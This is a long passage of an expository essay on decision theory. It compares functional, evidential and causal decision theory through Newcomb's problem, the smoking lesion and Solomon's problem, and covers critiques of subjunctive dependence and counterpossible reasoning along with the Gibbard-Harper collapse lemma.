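This affects which bets are worth taking. A ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *and* Neptune shows 669,168 is worth nothing, though it would be worth $25 if the displays were independent. A ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* Neptune shows 669,168 is certain to win, so it is worth buying at $2.

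When a correlation comes from an ordinary common cause, it disappears once the observer knows the cause. Suppose someone rolls a die and sends the result to Mongolia and Neptune in sealed envelopes. At each place, someone else rolls another die and adds the two numbers. The sums correlate for an observer who doesn't know the number in the envelopes. For someone who has read it, the sum in Mongolia gives no further information about the sum on Neptune. The number screens off one sum from the other, as the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. By contrast, an observer who knows everything about how the factory built the calculators and what they are about to do can still learn what the one on Neptune will show by looking at the one in Mongolia.

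The observer's remaining uncertainty is about arithmetic. Someone who knew all the consequences of their beliefs would already know the product and would learn nothing from either screen. Yudkowsky therefore presents the correlation as a feature of the observer's ignorance, and doesn't claim that an abstract multiplication acts on the machines. But no real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows. In particular, an agent that is still deliberating hasn't yet worked out what it will decide.

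Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the behavior of two physical systems *subjunctively depends* on a function when both systems compute it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes such systems as having the same results for logical rather than causal reasons.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down whatever a calculator in Paris displays, the scribe's notes depend on the sum both causally and subjunctively. But humans and aliens who had never been in contact could also build calculators that depended on the same sum. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the match is a coincidence and their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

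In Newcomb's problem, the predictor corresponds to the second calculator. Yudkowsky imagines an agent, Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., put the copy through the whole experiment, and fill the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. An onlooker could study every detail of Andy's state at 7 a.m. without working out what he would do, and would still learn what the copy did by watching Andy choose.

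The predictor doesn't have to run an exact copy. When a teacher told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, he found the answer, 5,050, without adding them one by one. A predictor could similarly take shortcuts by ignoring whatever makes no difference to Andy's choice, such as the color of the walls. If its shortcuts sometimes fail, the dependence is weaker but still exists. Similarly, although a cosmic ray could make one of the calculators show the wrong number, the other is still good evidence of what it will show.

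### Adding the function to the graph

Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, adds a node to the causal graph for the result of the computation. For the calculators, arrows run from the factory to the two machines, and from the unknown product to the two displays. For Andy, this node is the output of his decision process, with arrows to his own choice and to the copy's choice, which determines what is in the box. If the predictor uses a fallible shortcut, Yudkowsky suggests an arrow from Andy's output to the prediction, with a probability attached.

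In FDT, the agent compares its options by intervening on this additional node. Write P for the agent's beliefs, G for its graph, x for what it has observed and V for the value of the outcome. The agent should choose the act a that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where E stands for expected value and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision function, given those beliefs, that graph and those observations. The corresponding formula for CDT has do(Act = a). In both, the do operator sets one node, updates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. An intervention on the act changes only the act's effects, while an intervention on the function's output also changes the prediction.

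In Newcomb's problem, if the agent sets the output to "one box", the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. The expected value is $990,000 for "one box" and $11,000 for "both", as under EDT. In the gum case, no arrow runs from the function's output to the gene, so the probability of the gene stays at 0.5 for both acts. The risks are 48.5% with gum and 55% without it, as under CDT.

| | What varies with the option | Are the contents of the box among these things? | Is the gene? |
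| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | Whatever the act is evidence about | Yes | Yes |
| CDT | Whatever the act causes | No | No |
| FDT | Whatever depends on the function's output | Yes | No |

An agent that follows FDT can be almost certain in advance that it will take one box and that the box is full, yet have no good reason to take the other box as well. To evaluate taking both, it has to suppose that its decision function outputs "both", and under that supposition the predictor would probably have left the first box empty. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to believe that its choice sends a signal into the past.

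This gives functional decision theorists an answer to Nozick. A dominance argument holds the state of the world fixed while the act varies. Functional decision theorists think this is legitimate for the gene, which doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision function, but not for the contents of the box, which do.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this can't settle the dispute. Causal theorists hold the contents of the box fixed and evidentialists let the gene vary, so each side can define dominance to suit itself. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare how well agents do, but they must then answer the objection that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrational people. A predictor could also reward people who always choose the alphabetically first option, and nobody would conclude that this was a good rule. They reply that the response of the predictor in Newcomb's problem depends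 only on the decision it predicts, not on how people reach that decision, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He denies that there is a neutral way to compare how well decision theories do. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for instance, FDT recommends taking one box even if the agent can see the million. Among agents who see a million dollars, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more, but FDT's followers are more likely to see the million in the first place. A designer who wanted an agent to prosper over its lifetime would care about that, but might still avoid FDT in a world where somebody penalized its followers. Schwarz finds FDT's recommendation in the transparent-box case "insane", though he grants that neither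 side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. A causal theorist can accept that predictors differ from genes in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and still see no reason to leave the extra $1,000 behind.

### The lesion calculation

The smoking lesion needs a more complicated graph than the gum case because Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the lesion affects what the agent wants. Escaping cancer is again worth $1,000,000, but smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent with the lesion and −$1 to an agent without it. Fiona, their FDT agent, can't observe her own preferences, so she doesn't know whether she is running the decision function that uses a smoker's preferences or the one that uses a non-smoker's. The graph has arrows from both functions' outputs to her act, and the lesion determines which output takes effect. It has no arrows from either output to the lesion or to cancer.

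Suppose that Fiona does in fact have the smoker's preferences. Let p be the probability she gives to having the lesion, and q the probability she gives to the non-smoker's function outputting "smoke". She evaluates her options by setting the output of the smoker's function, which gives

Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

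The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of escaping cancer, for an agent with the lesion, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance, for an agent without it. These amounts have the same weights in both lines because changing the output doesn't change the probability of the lesion. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000. For example, if p is 0.5 and q is 0, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining is worth $500,000.

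The advantage is less than the full $1,000 because Fiona doesn't know whether the output she is setting controls her body. If she lacks the lesion, the non-smoker's function is in control, and the output of the smoker's function doesn't affect what she does. But smoking is still better for any p above zero.

If Fiona had the non-smoker's preferences, the same method would favor refraining by (1 − p) × $1. So FDT agents smoke if they have the lesion and refrain if they don't. The correlation between smoking and the lesion disappears among EDT agents who all abstain, but in a population of FDT agents, smoking would be a perfect sign of the lesion. Under FDT, that gives Fiona no reason to refrain, because refraining wouldn't make her less likely to have the lesion.

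It is strange that Fiona can't tell whether she likes smoking. Ellery Eells, who proposed the tickle defence, objected that the problem looks contrived once someone spells this out, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. Fiona also values smoking at $1,000 even if she lacks the lesion and would dislike it. The smoke-loving robots in the earlier thought experiment were inconsistent in the same way.

If Fiona could observe her preferences, she would know from a taste for smoking that she had the lesion. Then p would be 1 and smoking would be better by the full $1,000. But EDT would also recommend smoking, because her taste would screen off the act from the lesion. So on this problem, FDT's recommendation is better than EDT's only for agents who don't fully know their own motives.

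Unlike the tickle defence, FDT also seems to handle genes that don't work through desire. Suppose a gene changed the rule by which people decide, so that nobody felt a craving that revealed whether they had it. In a graph of this case, the gene would help determine which function an agent runs, but there would still be no arrow from the function's output back to the gene. Under FDT, the agent should therefore smoke, however little it knows about itself.

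### Supposing that a function gives a different output

These results depend on the arrows, which Yudkowsky and Soares put in by hand. CDT needs a graph too, but Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable account for arrows that come from a function's output, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

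The difficulty is that a function's output couldn't have been different. If Fiona's function outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose something mathematically impossible and work out what else would be true.

On the standard accounts of subjunctive conditionals, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every such conditional with an impossible "if" part is true. Huang and Wen (2026) give two examples in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false. The standard accounts make both true because squaring the circle is impossible. They would likewise make it true that the opaque box would be empty if Fiona's function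 output "both", and also true that it would be full.

Huang and Wen avoid this result with a logic that includes worlds where the laws of logic fail. But a model can assign truth values in those worlds arbitrarily, so the logic allows the two sentences about Hobbes to differ in truth value but does not determine which one is true. Defenders of FDT need a reason to think that, if the output were different, the prediction would be too but the gene would not.

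Schwarz thinks there are no good models of how to suppose impossible things, and he has three more specific worries. One comes from proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. An FDT agent that reasoned like this could conclude that the second box would contain anything, even a round square.

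He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. While supposing that its function outputs "both", the agent would presumably still be certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function does not output "both". This is a problem because Yudkowsky and Soares use a theorem of Joyce's to show that FDT is a form of expected utility theory, and Schwarz points out that the theorem requires coherence.

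Finally, a hypothesis about what FDT outputs is not limited to one time and place. If an agent supposes that FDT gives a different output for this problem, it is unclear whether it should hold FDT's outputs for other problems fixed. If it shouldn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of another act in a completely different problem.

Schwarz gives an example of how far the supposition might reach. A man deciding whether to have children is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having them. In the comments, a reader called James objected that the father's choice must have been different, since his own existence didn't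 depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the son only needs some reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and asked to see FDT properly applied to the case. It is hard to say who is right without a rule for what should vary along with the output.

### Schwarz's alternative and the defenders' replies

Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in this decision problem. Some possible agents choose one box and others choose both, so neither supposition is mathematically false.

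For the gene and the predictor, this seems to give the answers FDT is supposed to give, using only ordinary causal graphs. The predictor examines what kind of agent it is dealing with, so if the agent imagines intervening on what kind of agent it was before the examination, the prediction changes but the gene, which came first, does not. The agent therefore takes one box and chews the gum, for the same reason that a causal agent would have committed itself in advance to taking one box but not to abstaining from gum. The agent has to intervene, because if it merely conditions on being the kind of agent who chews gum, the gene becomes more likely and EDT's original problem returns.

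Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar idea, in which the agent imagines deciding with a different function. They argued that the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor's model being different, and would again need to know how to imagine that. The objection seems weaker if the agent imagines having used the other function since before the predictor examined it, because the change in the model would then be an ordinary effect.

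Schwarz's alternative doesn't cover every case that FDT does. Suppose two people who reason identically play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. FDT recommends cooperating because both players compute the same function. An agent that considered only the causal intervention would lack this reason, because intervening on what kind of agent one player is doesn't affect the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a satisfactory theory of impossible suppositions, but consider the problem technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to know how a particular predictor's prediction would change if the agent's own output did, so it doesn't have to evaluate every impossible supposition. People already have some ability to notice when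 others are predicting them.

Yudkowsky's earlier paper adds that an agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible. It can treat each of them as a possibility, as the observer does with the two candidates for 678 × 987. This is a good reply for an agent that hasn't made up its mind, but it is less helpful to Fiona, who is almost certain she will take one box and still has to evaluate taking both.

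### Whether two systems compute the same function

Even with a theory of impossible suppositions, FDT's followers would need to know which systems compute their decision function. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there may be no fact of the matter. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Nothing inside the calculators determines whether they run the same algorithm. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the machines run different algorithms. If the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm in different notation.

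An account that treated any matching pattern as the same algorithm would be too broad. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match an agent's decision function. On that account, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, raises a similar problem about predictors. Unless a predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, the two compute different functions. The agent would then have to know how one mathematical function would differ if another were different, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't see how that question could have an answer, even in Newcomb's problem.

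An obvious repair is to treat the function's output as evidence. The agent could ask what it would expect to find in the box if it *learned* that its function outputs "one box". This gives a clear answer about the predictor, but also about the lesion. An agent that doesn't know its own preferences should become more confident that it has the lesion if it learns that its function outputs "smoke". It would then refrain from smoking, which is the advice Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT for giving.

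Bentham's Bulldog considers limiting the repair to evidence about other algorithms, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. But if an algorithm checked people for the lesion and made carriers less healthy and more likely to smoke, the agent's output would be evidence about what another algorithm does, and the agent would again refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares reported in 2017 that some functional decision theorists hoped for a version of FDT that conditions on the function's output, but that nobody had formally defined the probabilities it would need.

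Bentham's Bulldog also claims that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. Levinstein argued for it with Soares in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but he turned out not to hold the view.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply by a published decision theorist who asks to be counted as a supporter of FDT, concedes that the theory is underdefined as it stands. It proposes a version that needs neither impossible suppositions nor a general definition of sameness. The agent first works out what CDT recommends, then looks for processes elsewhere that match its own decision process once it relabels their inputs and outputs. MacAskill's two calculators match in this sense, because adding or removing a minus sign turns one machine's answers into the other's.

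If the agent finds a process that likely matches its own, it works out which choice would be best assuming that process makes the same choice, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. It departs from CDT only if it expects to gain. This handles the case of the economy, since nobody has given an agent any reason to believe in such a match, or any way to profit from it.

Evidence for a match can be that two machines run the same code, or that a tester has tried many inputs without making two programs disagree. A faithful simulation of the agent easily meets this standard, so the agent takes one box. There is no evidence that the lesion itself changes with the agent's decision, so the agent smokes. This version also handles the algorithm that checks for lesions. Its behavior depends on the lesion and not on the agent's reasoning, so it isn't a match, however strongly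 the two correlate.

The essay also recommends checking a supposed predictor with randomized trials, but the timing matters. If experimenters examined people first and then tossed a coin to decide how many boxes each person took, neither a genetic test nor even a perfect simulation of their reasoning would do better than chance. To tell the two apart, the experimenters would have to intervene before the examination, changing how people were inclined to choose, and then see whether the predictions changed too. This would be an experimental version of the precommitment test.

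The pragmatic version makes FDT's distinction much easier to apply, but some of the original difficulty remains. The agent still assumes that a matching process would have chosen differently if the agent had. Successful tests give it good reason to rely on that assumption, but they don't explain what makes it true. The advice also depends on how good the agent is at finding matches. Two people could face the same predictor and payoffs, yet the one who recognizes a simulation of herself should take one box, while the one who misses it should take both.

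## The proposal that evidential decision theory measures subjunctive dependence

An FDT agent has to work out which other processes share its reasoning, and nobody has a general method for this. An EDT agent doesn't need to do this. If a predictor has modelled the agent, the prediction will correlate with the agent's choice, and the agent's conditional probabilities can reflect that correlation even if the agent doesn't know how the predictor works.

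This suggests a more favorable interpretation of EDT, in which the theory measures how much a hidden fact, such as whether Solomon has charisma, varies with the choice. That is much closer to what an FDT agent needs to know than critics' usual description of EDT as using an act to guess at the fact. None of the standard statements of EDT describes it as measuring this variation, so the interpretation is not a position EDT's defenders hold.

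### A difference between two probabilities

Suppose that sending for the woman is worth 1 to Solomon, and that lacking charisma costs him 10 because of the revolts. Write A for sending and S for lacking charisma. Under EDT, the value of sending minus the value of refraining is

V(A) − V(not-A) = 1 − 10 × [P(S | A) − P(S | not-A)]

Solomon should therefore send for her if the difference in the brackets is below 0.1, and refrain if it is above 0.1. The formula doesn't include P(S), his overall probability of lacking charisma.

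Two kings each think they are 10% likely to send. The first puts his probability of lacking charisma at 70% if he sends and 20% if he refrains, which makes it 25% overall. The second puts it at 52% and 50%, or about 50% overall. The second king has much more reason to worry about his charisma, yet under EDT he should send and the first king should refrain. EDT's verdict seems to depend on how closely a king's charisma goes with his choice, rather than on how likely he is to be charismatic.

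This is exact only if the act is worth the same in every state. Gum helps carriers of the gene more than it helps other people, so the overall level of risk has a small effect there. Using the death rates from the gum table, the risk from chewing minus the risk from abstaining is

−0.03 + 0.81 × [P(gene | chew) − P(gene | abstain)] − 0.07 × P(gene | abstain)

The last term can never exceed seven percentage points, while the middle one can reach 81.

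The measure can be large only while Solomon is unsure whether he has charisma. If he became certain that he lacked it, both conditional probabilities would be 1 and the difference between them would be zero.

### Why "the true state of the world" is a poor contrast

EDT, CDT and FDT all work from the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, and none gives the agent access to the true state of the world. All three also treat Solomon's charisma as fixed. An evidential Solomon who imagines refraining assigns a different probability to his having charisma, but he doesn't think that refraining would give him any. Describing the proposal as the view that EDT measures dependence rather than estimating the true state is therefore misleading.

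CDT doesn't take the true state into account any more than EDT does. In the example above, CDT's formula makes sending better by exactly 1, however likely Solomon is to lack charisma.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a better way to compare the theories. They write the expected utility of an act a as

Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is its probability in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. All three theories fit this formula and differ only in how the agent constructs the scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which an agent makes from its beliefs but doesn't itself believe. They borrow a phrase from the causal theorist James Joyce, who said that decision theories disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate actions.

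On this account, the theories differ in which correlations an agent keeps when it imagines acting. An EDT agent keeps all of them, including those that a CDT or FDT agent would drop. The proposal is therefore a claim about what the larger set of correlations kept by an EDT agent includes.

### Three versions of the proposal

The strongest version of the proposal is that EDT always measures subjunctive dependence. A weaker version makes this claim only about agents with full self-knowledge. A third is that EDT *ought* to measure subjunctive dependence, and that an agent makes a mistake when its probabilities include other correlations.

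The bold version is false. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence so that a mere statistical correlation doesn't count, and P(S | A) − P(S | not-A) is a measure of statistical correlation. The sign of this difference also doesn't show whether S depends on A or A depends on S. Whenever A makes S more likely, S makes A more likely, because both hold exactly when P(A and S) exceeds P(A) × P(S). If a gene makes people chew gum, people who chew gum are more likely to have the gene, even though having the gene doesn't depend on chewing.

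Yudkowsky and Soares give a more ordinary example of the same thing. A woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. Suppose that such a man is there one time in a thousand, that she always takes the $1 when he is, and that otherwise she takes it by mistake one time in a thousand. The probability that he is there is then about 50% given that she takes the $1, and zero given that she takes the $100. Her expected payoff is therefore about $500 given that she takes the $1, and $100 given that she takes the $100. The correlation arises because she responds to the man's presence, which doesn't depend on her choice.

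The woman herself would not make this mistake if she had looked around and seen nobody. She would know that her usual reason for taking the $1 was absent, so taking it would be evidence only of a slip. The cautious version of the proposal extends this point to everything that influences a choice.

### An agent that knows everything about itself except its answer

Suppose an agent knows every physical fact that shapes its choice, including its desires, beliefs, decision rule and any effects its genes have on these. Let K be all of these facts, and let F be the output of its decision function. The agent hasn't finished deliberating, so it doesn't yet know F.

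If the agent always does what its function outputs, then learning its act amounts to learning the output:

P(S | A = a, K) = P(S | F = a, K)

Now compare learning the output with setting it by an intervention. An intervention deletes the arrows that run into F from its causes. Those arrows could carry information about S only if the agent was unsure about the causes, and it already knows them. So

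P(S | F = a, K) = P(S | do(F = a), K)

EDT uses the probability on the left-hand side of the first equation, and FDT uses the one on the right-hand side of the second. For this agent, the two theories give the same advice.

Yudkowsky and Soares state a related result, that EDT, CDT and FDT agree whenever an agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, except perhaps the output of the agent's decision function. The argument above also covers cases where a prediction depends on that output. EDT and FDT still agree there, but CDT differs from them.

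The argument also explains why the remaining correlations should involve shared computation. If K fixes the function and its inputs, the output follows mathematically. The agent is like someone who has inspected a calculator completely but hasn't done the sum. When it learns its answer, it learns about anything else that performs the same calculation, and about whatever those things affect. It doesn't learn about a gene that came before the calculation and whose influence it already knows.

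With the figures used for the gum case and Newcomb's problem, the probabilities vary with the choice as follows:

| | Change in the probability of the gene if the agent chews instead of abstaining | Change in the probability of a full box if the agent takes one box instead of both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | 0 | 0 |
| EDT, using population figures | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| EDT, with full self-knowledge | 0 | 0.98 |
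| FDT | 0 | 0.98 |

This is the most attractive form of the proposal. It gives the two answers many people want, taking one box in Newcomb's problem and chewing the gum in Solomon's problem, without requiring the agent to suppose that its function gives an impossible output. The agent only has to imagine learning which output its function actually gives.

However, the agent must know all the causes of its answer without knowing the answer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent certain of K would also be certain of F. The argument needs a kind of probability that allows an agent to be uncertain about the results of calculations it hasn't finished. Yudkowsky and Soares assume something similar for FDT, whose agents have a variable for the value of 6,288 + 1,048 and can be less than certain that it is 7,336.

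A correlation that exists because of what the agent doesn't know also need not come from a shared calculation. For example, an agent might find a proof that links its choice to a fact that doesn't depend on that choice at all. So even an agent with perfect knowledge of physical causes may be left with correlations that don't reflect subjunctive dependence.

### Mennen's claim and its withdrawal

Mennen's *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a version of this idea. It objects that the usual analysis has Solomon update only on information about himself that other people could have. Solomon also knows that he would send for the woman if nothing discouraged him. He should already conclude from this that he is probably uncharismatic, and refraining out of fear of a revolt wouldn't change what he would have done without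 that fear. His final decision therefore gives him no further information about his charisma.

This is the tickle defence, which Mennen hadn't come across. But he also claimed that this "more complete view" of EDT was isomorphic to timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. He later added a note to the post saying the comments had shown the isomorphism claim to be false.

The main objection, from a commenter called benelliott, was that as an agent learns more about itself, the tickle defence removes every correlation that its act doesn't cause. The agent then always takes the dominant option if there is one, unlike an agent that follows timeless decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the agent could work out by introspection whether it was a one-boxer, infer what was in the opaque box, and take both boxes.

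Mennen wasn't convinced by the example, because the prediction depends on the agent's final decision, so noticing an early inclination doesn't settle what is in the box. A later commenter thought Mennen had been right the first time, and added that an agent could find out for certain what it would do only by simulating itself completely. If it did this as part of its strategy for Newcomb's problem, the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on forever.

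These are good replies, and they support the cautious version of the proposal. But Mennen accepted that EDT has a "fatal flaw" when the boxes are transparent. An agent that can see the million learns nothing about it from its choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, while FDT still recommends taking one. The theories therefore aren't equivalent. They can still agree before the agent has seen what is in the box, as long as what it knows about itself doesn't already settle what it will choose.

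Benelliott also changed Solomon's problem so that temptation was no guide to charisma. In this version, all rulers might feel the same temptation, but charismatic rulers would eventually find a reason to resist it, while uncharismatic rulers would find a reason to give in. The later commenter replied that an ideally rational agent couldn't have a trait that changed its conclusions in this way. He added that if the people could tell how a ruler's reasoning would end, they would be predictors, and Solomon should refrain for the same reason that he should take one box. This reply seems right about the people, but it doesn't address the possibility that the trait affects the reasoning, as the lesion does in Neal's story. The argument from self-knowledge would then apply only if Solomon also knew about that influence.

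### The collapse result

A result about CDT also connects EDT to something that sounds like dependence. Gibbard and Harper (1978) based CDT on the probability of the subjunctive conditional "if I were to do A, S would happen", or A □→ S. They also proved that if the agent takes it as given that it does A, the probability of this conditional is P(S | A). Fusco (2017), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that this result is awkward for both critics and defenders of CDT.

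The proof starts from two principles about these conditionals. One is modus ponens, which means that if A and A □→ S are both true, then S is true. The other is conditional excluded middle, which means that either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true.

Suppose A is true. If A □→ S is also true, then S follows by modus ponens. Conversely, suppose S is also true. If A □→ S were false, then A □→ not-S would be true by conditional excluded middle, and not-S would follow by modus ponens, contradicting S. So whenever A is true, A □→ S is true exactly when S is.

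The rest follows from the definition of conditional probability, as long as P(A) is above zero:

P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S | A)

Conditional excluded middle is controversial. Nobody knows whether Bizet and Verdi would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots, and on David Lewis's theory "they would have been Italian" and "they would not have been Italian" are both false. But rejecting the principle is not enough to avoid the result. Fusco notes that strong centering is enough for the proof, which is roughly the principle that no other possible world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself. Fusco also proves a version for Lewis's form of CDT, in which the conditionals concern the *chance* that S would have if the agent did A.

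In the smoking case, for example, the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to smoke or abstain, its overall probability of cancer is 0.5.

| Probability that the agent would get cancer | Before choosing | After learning that it smokes | After learning that it abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| if it were to smoke | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
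| if it were to abstain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

CDT compares the two figures in the "before choosing" column, so it evaluates both subjunctive conditionals as they look to the agent now. EDT compares the 0.8 in the top row with the 0.2 in the bottom row, so it evaluates each conditional as it would look to an agent that had just performed the act in question.

### Whether the later view is the better one

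People generally know more after an event than before it, which may seem to favor EDT. Egan, who devised the case of Paul and the button, argued that agents should use the causal views they expect to have once they have acted. In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. She is fairly confident that she would hit him, but a brain lesion causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. If she shoots, she will have reason to think that she has the lesion and is about to miss. Egan thought that she shouldn't shoot, although he agreed with causal theorists about taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Fusco points out that weighting the conditionals as Egan suggested turns CDT back into EDT, which recommends taking only one.

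Fusco's later chapter, *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* (2022), quantifies the change of view in a variant where Mary considers posting a bomb to the tyrant and the lesion makes people get addresses wrong. Success is worth 1,000 to her, and sending the bomb to a stranger is worth −1,000. She begins 90% confident that she would get the address right, so posting the bomb has a causal value of 800. Once she has posted it, her confidence falls to 25% and the value to −500. She would then pay someone 100 to intercept the package, and end up worse off than if she had done nothing.

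Fusco nevertheless defends CDT. An agent can choose whether its future evidence will favor S, but not whether S is true. The agent is like a messenger who has always been reliable because he sends only signals he believes. If someone pays him to send a particular signal whatever he believes, he shouldn't later treat that signal as new evidence that the message was true. On this view, an agent that expects its own choice to change its beliefs has no general reason to defer to the new beliefs in advance.

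The comparison works well for the gum, because someone who abstains to look like a non-carrier has sent the signal without the usual reason for it. It works less well for a predictor who has modelled the agent's reasoning and foresees the choice whatever its motive. Here the later view is reliable, and causal theorists need a different reason to disregard it, namely that the choice doesn't affect the contents of the box.

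Building causation more explicitly into the conditional does not help either. Dorothy Edgington proposed weighting each outcome by the probability, given the act, that the act will causally influence that outcome. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, finds that this again produces EDT's advice. Suppose smoking is worth 1 with cancer and 11 without it, and quitting is worth 0 with cancer and 10 without it. The probability of cancer is 0.6 for smokers and 0.2 for quitters, and the difference is entirely due to a gene.

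Edgington wanted smoking to come out as the better choice, since it doesn't cause cancer. But one possible outcome is "a short life with the joy of smoking", and smoking causes the joy. Mohajeri argues that smoking therefore influences the whole outcome, so the outcome gets its full weight of 0.6. Smoking is then worth 5 and quitting 8, the same values as under EDT.

A causal theorist might deny that causing part of an outcome counts as influencing the whole. Mohajeri has a second argument that avoids this objection. The probability that an act happens and brings about an outcome can't exceed the probability that both happen, so Edgington's weights can't be higher than EDT's. EDT's weights add up to 1, so if any of Edgington's were lower, hers would add up to less than 1 and would not give an average of the outcomes' values.

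### Why subjunctive conditionals are not subjunctive dependence

The collapse result shows that EDT weighs subjunctive conditionals, but it does not prove the bold version of the proposal, because a subjunctive conditional can be true without subjunctive dependence. Once the agent takes A as given, "if I were to do A, S would happen" is true exactly when S is, even if S has nothing to do with A. For example, if it rains on a day when Solomon sends for the woman, then it is true on that day that it would rain if he sent for her.

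Testing whether S depends on the act requires comparing what would happen under both acts from a single point of view. In the table for the smoking case, this means comparing the two figures in the same column. They are equal in every column, as they should be, because smoking doesn't affect the gene. EDT yields a difference only because it uses figures from different columns.

The same table for Newcomb's problem would have the same pattern. An agent that has taken one box is 99% confident that the opaque box is full, and on Gibbard and Harper's account it is equally confident that the box would have been full if it had taken both. But under FDT, the agent should think that the box would probably have been empty if its function had output "both". This conditional is about the function's output rather than the bodily act. The collapse result involves no conditionals of this kind, so it gives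 no reason to treat the predictor differently from the gene.

### Changing what evidential decision theory measures

The remaining recommendation is that EDT should measure subjunctive dependence. An agent following it would count the correlation with the predictor and ignore the correlation with the gene, even if the agent lacked the self-knowledge that would make the correlation with the gene disappear.

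An evidentialist can deny that anything needs correcting. Someone who applies a population statistic to an agent with unusual reasons for abstaining has made a mistake by EDT's own standards, because the probability leaves out relevant evidence. But if the agent has no further evidence, its 95% and 5% may be accurate. Anyone who calls them wrong *for the purpose of deciding* is rejecting EDT's rule about which probabilities to use.

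The correction also requires information that the probabilities don't contain. A difference of 0.9 could come from a gene or a predictor, so the agent needs something like FDT's graph to know which correlations to keep.

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a method for drawing such graphs. It defines causation among logical facts through conditional independence, the same relation that helps researchers draw ordinary causal graphs. Two versions of the method start from the agent's own probabilities and need an agent that can temporarily forget what it knows, because facts that are already certain don't correlate with anything. A third version compares arguments for the facts instead. Very loosely, two facts are connected if having a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other. This works even for facts the agent already knows, though the resulting graphs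 still need to be checked against intuitions about logical causation.

The post also distinguishes two changes that would turn EDT into a version of FDT. The first is to cut the connections that run into the agent's decision from its causes. The second is to make the agent forget any observation that lies downstream of its decision in the logical graph. The version of FDT closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's makes both changes. A hybrid would make only the second, and the post leaves open whether this would be better.

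Full self-knowledge makes the first change unnecessary, because an agent that already knows the causes of its choice learns nothing more about them from choosing. It does not produce the second. An EDT agent that has seen a full box takes the box to be full whichever option it considers, so the correlation between its choice and the box's contents disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent instead uses the observation to identify which output of its function it is now choosing, namely the output for an agent that sees a full box. The prediction can still depend on that output after the agent has looked.

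## Cases in which correlation and subjunctive dependence differ

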